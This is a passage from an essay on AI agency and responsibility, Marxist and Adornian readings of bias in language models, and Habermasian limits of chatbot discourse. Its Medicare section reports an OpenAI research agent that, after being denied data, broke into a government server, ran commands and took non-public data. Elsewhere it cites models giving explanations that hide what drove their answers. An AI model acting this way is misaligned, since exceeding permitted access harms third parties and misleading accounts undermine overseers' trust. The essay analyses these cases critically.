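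Rehak is more convincing on purposes. People do set the goals of AI systems, and companies have an interest in others forgetting this. As Rehak accurately says of self-driving cars, people set the goals and rules from outside, and the system then pursues them flexibly. Most of the disagreement is about how much that flexibility matters. It matters very little when a navigation app chooses between two roads, but much more when a system can write and run programs, look for another source when one denies it access, and work for hours unsupervised.

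Rehak allows for this in part, saying that outcomes are "primarily" the result of design decisions as long as nobody has built artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly the full range of human abilities). But Rehak includes random factors and errors in "design decisions". If designers' errors count as their decisions, no event could be evidence against the claim. It is more informative to separate what the designers chose from what they only made possible.

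### Acting for an owner

Recognising an AI system as an agent need not take responsibility away from its owner, though Rehak assumes that it does. In employment law, an employer can be liable for what an employee does on the job, even against orders. In 1862 an English court considered a driver for the London General Omnibus Company who had pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. The court still held the company liable, because the driver had been doing the company's business, however badly.

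Corporations are a less reassuring comparison. A parent company can own a subsidiary that signs contracts, pollutes a river and goes bankrupt, and the parent's shareholders will usually lose no more than they invested. Lawmakers created this protection to encourage investment, and it shows that owners can hide behind an actor when the law lets them. A legislature that gave AI systems similar legal standing could produce what Marxists fear. The risk is greater because a chatbot, unlike a driver, has no wages or career to lose, so shifting blame from the company to the software may leave nobody accountable.

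There is some evidence that wording matters even where the law stays the same. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people about a portrait made with AI, like one Christie's had sold for $432,000. Describing the software as an agent rather than a tool made people see it as more humanlike and changed how they divided responsibility and credit among the people involved. Judging a painting is different from judging a crime or a lost job, but the experiment suggests that the criticism has some basis.

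### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Some people described the break-in as something the agent did, and others as something the company did. Comparing the two versions can show what each leaves out.

The incident can be described with the AI agent as the actor. An unreleased model had a research task about medical spending. According to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the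 server's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file and read it back. It obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, deleted anything or arranged to return.

This version explains things that a story about the company cannot. It shows that the agent changed its method after a setback but kept the same goal, which is the pattern an observer would look for when identifying intentions in List's sense. It also shows where a more restrained system would have done something else, such as reporting that the figures were not public. Preventing a repeat requires knowing why the agent didn't do that, and part of the reason is what its training had rewarded. This version also separates the incident from ordinary spying, since nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted Australian health statistics enough to steal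 them. Some of the data has since become public, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

But this version makes the break-in look like something a wayward machine did on its own. The same report calls the agent "rogue". The *Terms of Reference* for an official review, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), also make the model the subject. They describe "a non-public OpenAI model undertaking mis-aligned activity", where "misaligned" means contrary to the developers' intentions. Someone who reads only these descriptions will not learn who gave the model an internet connection.

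If OpenAI is treated as the actor, the account also covers what the company did before and after the incident. OpenAI ran an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, on a network from which the agent could reach other people's computers. Nobody at the company stopped the agent, and it took weeks for anyone there to notice. The security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing. OpenAI waited almost another month to tell Australia, and then emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

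Most of the political anger was about these things, all of which people could have done differently. In *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Pearlman (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's response was "not good enough". Kwon described the breaches themselves as accidental.

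The wording of the apologies fits the Marxist suspicion rather well. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) makes "our models" the subject when it describes accessing the websites, and "we" the subject when it says the response should have been handled better. The post described access the models were "not authorised" to have. A week later, in an opening statement that appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Kwon spoke of access they were "not directed to" make. The second phrase, which the omnibus company could also have used about its driver, concerns what OpenAI had asked for, when the permission that mattered was Australia's to give.

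Yet the public could still see who owned the agent. SBS News' headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) says the agent did the hacking, but it also names the company. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, and several Australian experts called for the company's prosecution. The Kenyan labellers and the people who wrote forum posts are much easier to overlook than a famous company that has already apologised, and headlines about agents are unlikely to draw attention back to them.

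Making OpenAI the only actor also leaves things out. It may suggest that somebody ordered the break-in, or that a better-run company would not have the problem. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) covers a similar incident involving the same company, but the agent with the fake identities in the British security test ran on an Anthropic model. "OpenAI" also refers to many people with very different amounts of influence over what the company does. Using only the company's name would hide the difference between an engineer who asked for tighter controls and an executive who refused them. It also leaves out the weakness in the Medicare server, which was there before the agent found it.

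The dispute between Latour and his critics has practical consequences here. Someone following Latour's advice would trace the email from one inbox to the next and discover the daily sweep, which Services Australia can fix. A Marxist would ask why a company would give an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet, and would look at what the company stood to lose by moving more slowly than its competitors. The published timeline covers the inbox in detail but includes little about the company's reasons.

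### Which version of the criticism survives

This case is evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot act, at least if acting means choosing among ways to reach a goal. Any explanation of why a question about medical spending ended in a break-in has to include the agent's choices. People set the goal, built the system and connected it to the internet, but "design decision" is a poor description of the break-in, because the designers did not choose it, did not expect it and took weeks to discover it.

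A narrower criticism holds up much better. Saying that an AI system caused something is an incomplete account, and it becomes misleading when people treat it as complete. A complete account also has to include who set the task, who could have stopped it and who stood to gain. How much is left out depends on the case. When a newspaper writes that AI has eliminated four hundred jobs at an insurer, naming the software as the cause hides nearly everything, because managers chose to cut the jobs. In the Medicare breach, people chose the conditions and the agent found the way in, so an account needs to include both.

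Australian officials seem to be moving towards such an account. At a November press conference announcing plans for an AI regulator, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", as if it were a gun. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), he then called for criminal law to keep up with how the technology "is able to act". The government has accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence that combines the two ideas. It would apply when a model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company that developed it has failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

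Under such a law the model could act and the company would still answer for it, which meets most of Rehak's worry about misplaced responsibility. Marx's worry would remain because the law relies on the word "reasonable", and courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what others in the same trade do. If every leading company tests its agents with few safeguards because it would otherwise fall behind, each can point to the others, and a court may apply a standard that competition has already set.

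## What does it mean to say that a model contains sedimented history?

Commodity fetishism explains why a tenant who asks a chatbot about a deposit doesn't notice the people whose old forum posts shaped the advice. It explains less about what remains of those people in the chatbot. Theodor W. Adorno called such remains sedimented history. He thought that past relations between people settle in things, words and artistic forms, as mud settles on a riverbed and hardens, until they look as if they had always been there.

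### How history comes to look natural

In a 1932 lecture, *The Idea of Natural History*, Adorno started from two words that people usually treat as opposites. By "nature" he meant whatever seems to have always existed and to be fixed in advance, and by "history" he meant change that brings something new. He took the term "second nature" from Georg Lukács, for a world of conventions that people have made but no longer recognise as their own. For example, nothing in the movements of the sun requires a seven-day week, yet the week feels as fixed as the seasons.

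Lukács thought only something like a resurrection could revive such dead conventions. Adorno preferred Walter Benjamin's approach, which treated them as a script that a patient reader could decipher.

The phrase "sedimented history" appears in Adorno's *Negative Dialectics* (1966), in an argument about what people lose when they classify things. A dictionary may correctly define a nurse as someone trained to care for the sick, but this leaves out the religious orders that ran hospitals, the medical schools that turned women away, and the managers who set nurses' pay on the assumption that a husband earned the main wage. These relations between nurses and other people helped make the job what it is. Adorno thought that such a history is both inside a thing and outside it, and that no single concept can capture it, so people have to group several concepts around the thing in what he called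 a constellation. He compared this to opening a safe with a combination instead of a single key.

Adorno's most developed examples come from music. *Adorno's Musical Fracture* quotes his view that a composer's material is never purely natural but "a social and historical product". In *Philosophy of New Music* (1949), he discussed the diminished seventh chord, which he found full of expression at the start of Beethoven's last piano sonata but worn out after decades of use in salon pieces. The notes had not changed, but composers could no longer use the chord without recalling its earlier uses. *Does "Critical Composition" (Still) Exist?* quotes the broader claim that artistic form is "sedimented content". For instance, a minuet in a Haydn symphony keeps the shape of a court dance even though it isn't played for dancing.

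In a passage in Verso's *Adorno's Motifs*, Adorno also complains about critics who forgot this and treated the old ways of describing music as natural. They used those descriptions as a standard, praising music that fitted and faulting music that didn't. Something similar can happen when software trained on past writing is used to judge new writing.

### Dead labour and the general intellect

Marx called the past work that remains in machines dead labour. The term raises the question of who owns this deposit, which Adorno's examples leave open. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx compared a hand tool with an automatic machine. A worker's skill guides the tool, but an automatic machine has skill of its own, and the worker mostly watches over it. Many people's knowledge went into the machine, but because the employer owns it, that knowledge confronts the worker as the employer's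 power. Marx wrote that capital thus absorbs the accumulated knowledge of the "social brain" and gets society's general progress "free of charge".

Another phrase from the same pages, "general intellect", is weak evidence that Marx foresaw language models, though writers on AI often quote it as if he had. Marx wrote the phrase in English, and the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, connects it with a British campaign for mass education in the 1820s. Martin Spence points out in *Marx against Marx* that the concept appears nowhere else in Marx's work and that these pages are mainly about fixed capital, meaning machinery and other durable equipment.

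In 1990 the Italian philosopher Paolo Virno broadened Marx's concept of the "general intellect" to include the knowledge people use to communicate, much of which no machine then contained. Language models have since put a good deal of that knowledge into equipment that companies own. Marx's less famous remarks about machinery describe this development better than his often-quoted term does.

*Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication* (Nieto, 2025) uses Marx's idea of objectification, which covers any human ability that people put into a lasting form. This describes what goes into a language model better than the narrower word "labour", because people who post jokes or complaints online are not usually working. On this account, a conversation with a chatbot has three parties: the user, the model and the "sedimented traces of anonymous others".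 Objectification is harmless in itself, and people could hardly live without it. It becomes alienation when somebody else owns what people have made and uses it against their interests.

Nieto then calls the conversation an extended monologue, in which users meet a version of their own habits of speech. This is hard to reconcile with the anonymous others, since a tenant who learns about a deadline for returning deposits has learned it from somebody else. A University of Chicago thesis, *The Man, The Artist, The Machine* (2026), argues that AI seems alien because we fail to recognise ourselves in what we have made. This argument has a related difficulty, because "we" includes both the Kenyan labellers and the shareholders, who differed greatly in what they put into the product and what they got out of it.

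### Did AI copy the brain or the workplace?

Pasquinelli argued in his book *The Eye of the Master* (2023) that AI owes more to the way people have organised work than to the brain, though engineers often describe neural networks, the kind of software behind language models, as inspired by the brain. He restates and revises the argument in his lecture *Vectors for Workers* (2025), which starts with Adam Smith's observation that people invented many machines by imitating tasks that a workshop had already divided up.

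The clearest case is an early attempt to mechanise calculation. In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and others broke the work into steps so simple that dozens of people could complete the tables by adding and subtracting.

Square numbers show how this is possible. The gaps between 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. The next gap must be 11, so the next square is 36. Somebody can keep extending this table by addition without knowing what a square is. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the same additions with gears. De Prony had already divided the job into steps a machine could perform, so Babbage did not have to know how a mathematician's brain works.

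Pasquinelli extends this history to the Perceptron, a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. According to Pasquinelli, Rosenblatt borrowed the Perceptron's mathematics from psychometrics, the field that produced intelligence tests. American psychologists had used such tests to rank people by class and race. Pasquinelli therefore sees bias in today's AI as a mechanised repetition of that ranking.

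The first part of this argument is stronger than the second, but Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on the Perceptron presented it as a model of how the brain stores information, so the comparison to the brain wasn't only added later for advertising. A technique also doesn't carry its first users' prejudices into every use. Engineers use much the same algebra to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Showing that a hiring program ranks people unfairly requires examining the data it learned from and what it does with applicants.

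In the lecture, Pasquinelli also admits that the book focused mostly on the division of labour. He adds three other influences on machines: conflict between workers and employers, how employers measure work, and the search for profit. This is a useful correction, because two firms can divide a job identically and still automate different parts of it, depending on where wages are high or staff are likely to strike.

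He also suggests, less convincingly, that the ratio between a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and the size of its training data indicates how much living labour has become dead labour. But a small model and a large one trained on the same text will have different ratios, even though the same people wrote that text.

Pasquinelli also expects models to deteriorate as they train on text that other models wrote, which is called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues produced this effect in 2024 by training each model on the output of the one before. In later experiments, keeping the original human text in the mix largely prevented it, and companies have since made models far more capable while using plenty of machine-written material. The lecture is wrong to say that models are "increasingly struggling" to produce consistent output.

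### What text, raters and instructions bring in

Separating the stages of building a model makes the idea of sediment easier to test, because different people influence each stage.

A model's training text depends on what people wrote down and what somebody then chose to keep. Engineers who collect web pages usually try to remove obscene or worthless ones. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used collection whose makers had removed every page containing a word on a banned list. This filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and about 6% of those in white-aligned English. The engineers wanted clean data and did not need to dislike African American English for their ordinary list of rude words to change whose language counted as normal.

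Training on human ratings brings the preferences of particular workers into a model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time, so on many questions another group might have taught the model something different. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. Models not trained on human feedback were closer to people with lower incomes, while those trained on it had moved towards liberal, well-educated and wealthier people.

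Company instructions differ from sedimented history. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and reversed it. The topic has a long history, but Grok suddenly began raising it because someone had edited its instructions that week. Calling this sediment would be misleading, and the immediate question is who is allowed to edit the instructions.

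### A century of stereotypes in word statistics

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Nikhil Garg and colleagues measured the part that comes from text. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. A program calculates these lists from a large body of text so that words that appear near similar words get similar lists. "Nurse" and "doctor" get similar lists because both appear near "hospital" and "patient".

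Garg and colleagues first averaged the lists for words such as "he" and "man", and did the same for words such as "she" and "woman". If *w* is the list for an occupation, *m* the average for men and *f* the average for women, the occupation's score is

‖*w* − *m*‖ − ‖*w* − *f*‖

where the vertical bars stand for distance. An occupation closer to the women's words gets a positive score. They then compared the scores with census figures for the people who actually did these jobs. In an embedding built from Google News articles, the scores accounted for about half of the variation between occupations in women's share of the workforce (r² = 0.499).

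The historical part of the study used separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century, built from American books, magazines and newspapers. As women entered more occupations, the words for those occupations moved closer to the words for women. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was no longer in the top hundred by 1990. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, and "passive" and "sensitive" by 1990.

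This is good evidence that word statistics preserve social relations. It also shows how hard those statistics are to sort into facts and prejudices. A program that associates nurses with women reflects a real pattern in employment, which is itself partly a result of who could get into medical school.

The comparison with rock fails for an ordinary language model because training doesn't keep texts from different periods in separate layers. Garg and colleagues could read the past in layers because someone had sorted their texts by decade. In an ordinary language model, a sentence from 1910 and one from 2020 adjust the same numbers, and the model keeps no general record of which text caused which change. Nieto, following Elena Esposito, describes models as operating in an "eternal present". A reader who finds an insulting remark about Asian people in an old newspaper can see how old it is,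 but when the same association affects a chatbot's answer, it has no date and appears in the same even tone as a plain fact such as the boiling point of water.

### What later training removes, hides and adds

Further training changes much of what a model has learned from text. The most revealing experiments test what a model says about a group separately from how it treats people who seem to belong to that group.

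In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models sentences in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the speakers were like, without mentioning race. The models chose adjectives for the African American English speakers that were more negative than those American students had chosen for Black people in a 1933 study. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, however, models trained on human feedback gave mostly flattering answers. That training had improved the answers to direct questions and done little to change the response to dialect. A description of standard English had become a norm for judging people, a shift from description to norm that Adorno also saw in music critics.

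In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found a similar gap. They tested eight models that companies had trained to avoid prejudice. The models could pass direct tests of bias but still gave stereotyped answers when asked to pair names with words or to choose which of two people should get a task.

Training can also add a pattern that we would not have predicted from the old labour market. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower than equally qualified white men. The preference for women may come from efforts to correct the old stereotype, although the experiment could not establish the cause.

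Companies have replaced the models in all three studies, so the size of these effects today is an open question. But the results show that a model doesn't simply repeat its sources, and that a polite answer doesn't prove the old associations are gone.

### Why not just say "biased data"?

The phrase "biased data" suggests that the data differ from some correct value, as when a thermometer always reads two degrees too high. Some problems in AI fit this description. Early face-analysis software made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, partly because its makers had too few pictures of darker-skinned women, and collecting more pictures helped.

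It is less clear what the correct association between "nurse" and "woman" would be. An engineer could match it to the workforce of 1910 or of today, or make it equal for men and women. The first two choices preserve some past arrangement, and the third describes a workforce that doesn't exist yet. An engineer may have good reasons to prefer the third, but those reasons will be about how people ought to live, and a cleaner dataset can't supply them. Adorno makes the general point in *Negative Dialectics*, where he rejects the search for a good, natural origin that people could return to. The C4 filter is a good example, because an attempt to get back to clean text produced a new distortion.

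Nieto reports Esposito's stronger claim that biased output is a sign of algorithmic success, because the system has reproduced the patterns it was given. This is right about the first stage of training, which rewards a model for reproducing those patterns. But the claim is too generous to a company that sells the system as a fair judge of job applicants, because a biased system fails by that standard.

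Useful and true things have histories, so calling something sedimented history need not be an accusation. In *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, Krämer describes the relations between tokens as "socially sedimented" knowledge and compares them to written arithmetic. A child who does long multiplication uses number symbols from India and methods that spread through Arabic writing. The child gets the right answer without knowing this history, and learning it gives the child no reason to doubt the answer.

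Some things that look natural are natural. *The Nature of Critique* (2024) argues that critics have become too quick to unmask natural limits, using sleep as its example. An employer who wants staff available all night would welcome the claim that the need for rest is a social construct. So a critic who finds that a model's association has a history still has to show what is wrong with it. With dialect, the wrong is that speakers are treated worse for saying the same thing.

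### From metaphor to mechanism

Adorno's idea suggests a claim that can be checked. If the history of a thing lies in its relations to many others, nobody should be able to remove that history by cutting one connection. This offers a reply to a sceptic, who could accept all these findings and still object that "sediment" explains nothing, since an engineer can describe the whole process as statistics. The objection is fair to many essays, which say that history is in the model but not where.

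Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg effectively ran this test in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), though not with Adorno in mind. Other researchers had corrected word embeddings by adjusting occupations such as "nurse" until they were no closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg found that "nurse" still sat close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so its neighbours still revealed its association with women after the direct link was removed. They then took the words that had originally been most strongly gendered and trained a simple program to predict from the corrected embeddings whether each had leaned male or female. For one well-known correction method, the program was right about 89% of the time.

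This supports Adorno on one point but counts against reading him as a theorist of word statistics. He wanted constellations to bring out what is particular about a thing, which classification misses. An embedding averages over thousands of uses of "nurse", so whatever was particular about any one nurse is lost.

A harder objection comes from systems that produce things found in no source. Krämer denies that chatbots understand language but calls their output original and not plagiarised. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, is a stronger example because it learned the board game Go without any records of human games. It played millions of games against itself, rediscovered some of the standard openings that human players had developed over centuries, and then came to prefer others that did not come from anyone's past play.

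People had supplied the rules of Go, including the rule that decides who wins. Similarly, when a company trains a model to write software by rewarding programs that pass a test, someone has written that test, even though the model may produce a program that is entirely new. If the test for a payroll program checks only that the totals are correct, training will do nothing to make the payslips clear to a cleaner checking for last week's overtime.

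## Can a chatbot take part in a discussion between equals?

A cleaner whose overtime is missing from a payslip might ask the payroll clerk about it, and the clerk might reply, "It'll be in next month's pay. You have to hand the form in by the 20th. I'm sorry, I did try to get it through." Habermas found his standard for criticising society in ordinary exchanges like this one. He died on 14 March 2026 without writing systematically about generative AI, so others have had to work out whether a chatbot doing the clerk's job could meet that standard.

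### Three ways to challenge an answer

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas argued that people who speak in order to reach an understanding make three "validity claims" at once, each of which the hearer can challenge. Suppose a cleaner's wages are late because a form missed the deadline, and a clerk apologises, says the money will arrive next month and promises to ring back. The clerk is claiming that the statement about the money is true. The cleaner can object that the clerk said the same last month, and the clerk can then open the record. The clerk is also claiming that it is right for the firm to hold staff to a deadline. The cleaner can reply that the supervisor signed the form late, and that nobody should wait a month for wages because of someone else's delay. Finally, the clerk is claiming to be sincere in apologising. No record can settle that, so the cleaner has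 to judge by what the clerk does next, such as ringing back as promised.

If both are ready to answer such challenges with reasons and change their minds when the reasons are good, they are engaged in communicative action. If the clerk only wants to get the cleaner off the phone, or hints that people who complain get fewer shifts, that is strategic action, which aims at getting one's way. Strategic action is not always wrong. A buyer haggling over a used car acts strategically, and the seller expects it.

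Habermas drew a test for rules from this. A rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in a real discussion. The firm's managers cannot show that a rule passes this test by imagining what the cleaners would say. The participants may earn very different wages, but they are equals in that any of them may raise a challenge and only reasons decide the outcome.

The clerk and the cleaner can argue about the deadline because they share many unspoken assumptions. Both know that rent falls due on a fixed day and that an apology should have some consequence. Habermas called this shared background the lifeworld. He used "system" for the markets and bureaucracies that coordinate people through money and official power, without anyone having to convince anyone else. Payroll belongs to the system, and nobody would want to debate every wage transfer.

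Habermas objected to money and power taking over parts of life that depend on people understanding one another, which he called the colonisation of the lifeworld. Reset DOC's *Habermas* describes it as an invasion of private and family life by commercial forces. For example, a teacher at a school that is short of pupils may start telling parents whatever will keep their children enrolled, instead of what the teacher thinks of the children's work. A product that a company sells to give advice about marriages and quarrels is another likely example, even when the advice is good.

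### What a chatbot lacks

Suppose the firm replaces the clerk with a chatbot that gives the same answer word for word. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that such systems can perform communication without being competent at it, where competence means knowing how to make claims that others can accept or reject for good reasons. According to Monti, each of the three claims depends on a relation that a chatbot lacks: to a world it lives in, to people it lives among as a peer, and to feelings of its own.

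The argument about truth has become outdated fastest. Monti says that a chatbot's statements derive from its training texts and that it has no direct access to the world to verify them. But a payroll chatbot connected to the firm's records can look up the cleaner's form. The agent that broke into the Medicare server created a file there and read it back, a simple way to check that its instructions had worked. Current systems can therefore verify facts to a considerable degree. Monti also means that chatbots do not live in the world they describe, and better tools will not change that. A chatbot cannot, for example, fall short on rent because a payment is late. But an accountant in another city can tell the cleaner the truth about the cleaner's wages without having anything at stake in them.

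Claims about what is right are harder for a chatbot, because they depend on the speaker's place among other people. Many chatbots now remember their users, so this one could recall telling the cleaner last month that the money was coming. With access to email, it could send the manager a complaint about the deadline. But it would still have no standing among the staff to lose by breaking a promise. Making the model more capable would not change this, because standing comes from other people.

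Monti says that speakers show their sincerity when their actions fit what they say about themselves. When chatbots only produced text, they had few actions to compare with their words. Agents also act, and a log can show whether one really tried to get the form through, perhaps more reliably than a clerk's word, though not whether the chatbot is sorry. Monti states that these systems have no subjective states, but nobody can currently test this claim about consciousness.

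Monti thinks it would help if chatbots could explain their answers, for instance by showing which sources mattered most. Many now cite web pages and write out their reasoning, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then often wrongly chose (A) on a new question and defended the choice without mentioning the pattern. People did much the same in an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. Shoppers comparing identical stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right and then praised its quality. Unreliable explanations are therefore a weak reason to exclude chatbots in particular, and engineers may be able to make chatbots' explanations more reliable.

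Monti also argues that a chatbot cannot contest its developers' rules, so if they ban a word, it can neither use the word nor argue against the ban. However, current chatbots can often argue quite well against their own restrictions when a user asks. Their arguments cannot get a restriction lifted, because the company decides that. Call-centre workers who must read from a script have a similar problem, although they can complain to a union or leave. So if the firm had already left the clerk nothing to discuss, replacing the clerk with a chatbot may take away less than Monti's comparison suggests.

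### Influence in one direction

Monti next argues that chatbots influence what users believe and want, but that this influence is not mutual. If the cleaner argues that the deadline is unfair, the chatbot may well agree, and then still tell the next cleaner to hand the form in by the 20th. A clerk who had changed their mind would take the new opinion into the next conversation and perhaps to the manager. Memory does not solve this if the chatbot remembers only what this one cleaner thinks. The company could collect such objections and retrain the model on them, but it would then choose which ones counted. The influence is one-sided because of how companies run their products, and it could stay that way however intelligent the models became.

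Authors and broadcasters also influence people without listening to them, but critics can answer an author in print, and viewers who saw the same programme can argue about it the next day. A chatbot adapts its wording to each user in private, so two people may never find out that it gave them different advice.

A chatbot's contributions can still be useful. Monti argued in *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024) that AI-written text can support mutual understanding, provided that people disclose where it came from and check its claims. If the payroll chatbot mentions a legal limit on late wages, the cleaners can look up the law and take the point to the manager. The merit of the point does not depend on who made it first. The chatbot has then contributed a reason, but the parties to the discussion are the cleaners and the manager, who have to live with what they agree.

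### The words people judge themselves by

Monti then turns from single conversations to a whole community's language, using the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of strong evaluation. In strong evaluation, people ask whether their desires are admirable or shameful, and they need words to do so. Someone who wants to turn down a promotion might call this wish lazy, modest or loyal to their family, and the word they choose may change their decision. People inherit such words from others and revise them by arguing. Monti fears that if chatbots supply much of this language, the range of words may narrow and people may find it harder to express a new or dissenting view.

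This is a prediction about society, and it would be no less likely if chatbots understood more. There is some evidence that their vocabulary spreads. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported in 2024 that speakers in academic talks on YouTube had begun using words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. But people don't use "delve" to judge their lives. They do use "gaslighting" to judge each other, and that word became popular without help from chatbots. Merriam-Webster named it word of the year for 2022 two days before ChatGPT came out. Chatbots may reinforce such words, but their influence is difficult to separate from that of films, therapists and social media, which were already spreading them.

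Monti concludes that whoever controls these systems could dominate people through language. One part of this is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, which happens when an institution's simple version of a value replaces a person's subtler one, as when a student who wanted to learn ends up wanting high marks. Monti thinks chatbots could capture values without simplifying them, because they can adapt a favoured vocabulary to each conversation. The other part is domination in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense, the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. A company that filters out certain political opinions has this capacity if its users have no say in the filter.

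Monti adds that the values chatbots express are erratic, but seems mistaken to treat this as a further source of arbitrary power. Pettit calls power arbitrary when it does not have to track the interests and ideas of the people under it. Random answers can be harmful, but nobody is exercising power through them. If the values were truly erratic, they would also be a poor means of steering the public. The better evidence for Monti is that owners can change overnight what a chatbot tells everyone, as someone at xAI did with Grok's instructions. Users noticed that change because it was clumsy, but they would be much less likely to notice a slight preference for one political vocabulary over another.

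The conclusion about domination does not depend on whether chatbots lack communicative competence. Lacking it is not enough to make something a source of domination, since a phrasebook also lacks it and dominates no one. Even if a future chatbot could mean what it said and answer for it, a company that could retrain it at will would still have unaccountable influence over the people who talked to it.

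### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine", an AI system named after Jürgen Habermas, to help people agree with each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements from these paragraphs. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the software combines the predicted rankings as in an election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves, write criticisms of the winner and rank a set of revised statements. A round takes about 15 minutes.

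The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. But the mediators were not professionals, and outside raters found the machine's statements clearer but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

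Groups were also less divided after using the machine. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, but their opinions had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, so the machine did not reduce division simply by siding with the majority. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people selected to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

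Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found evidence against the idea that the machine succeeds by using wording vague enough for everyone to accept. They had AI-simulated raters decide how each of the original statements would apply to particular cases, and counted a statement as ambiguous when the raters disagreed. The more ambiguous statements mostly turned strong agreement into weak agreement or indifference, and did not win over opponents. Simulated raters are an imperfect substitute for people, and in a separate test their scores matched human ones only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48).

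In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) makes a more basic objection, which clear wording does not answer. The participants never argue with one another. They write twice and rank twice, always in private, and software does the rest. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith aim for agreement but may not reach it, whereas the machine has to produce a winning statement every time. If the cleaners, the clerk and the manager used it to discuss the deadline, they might all endorse a sensible paragraph without the manager ever having to answer a cleaner's question.

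In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise or reject before any decision is made. This answers one of Palomo Hernández's complaints, that the machine treats its final statement as closing the debate. Tessler and colleagues also see privacy as an advantage because people may write what they would be embarrassed to say in front of others. They acknowledge that people who never meet may build less trust and empathy, and that machine statements written to win approval from very large groups could be bland and have little content.

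The original experiments leave the main question open. In the comparison without a mediator, people read and rated each other's opinions but could not reply to them, and their groups became no less divided. Nobody compared the AI mediator with five people talking to each other. People who used the mediator changed their positions, and it may have helped them see the force of other people's reasons. Researchers could test this by asking participants afterwards to explain the best argument against their own view.

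Later work has taken the approach out of the laboratory, with mixed results. In 2024 Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models and online discussions with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who arrived at joint statements that at least 84% of each side supported. The participants already wanted to cooperate, and the general public may be more reluctant. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a discussion when they learned that AI would facilitate it. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing still take up participants' time. This would save effort, but people would no longer hear objections and have to answer them themselves.

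### How often do people hand over their judgement?

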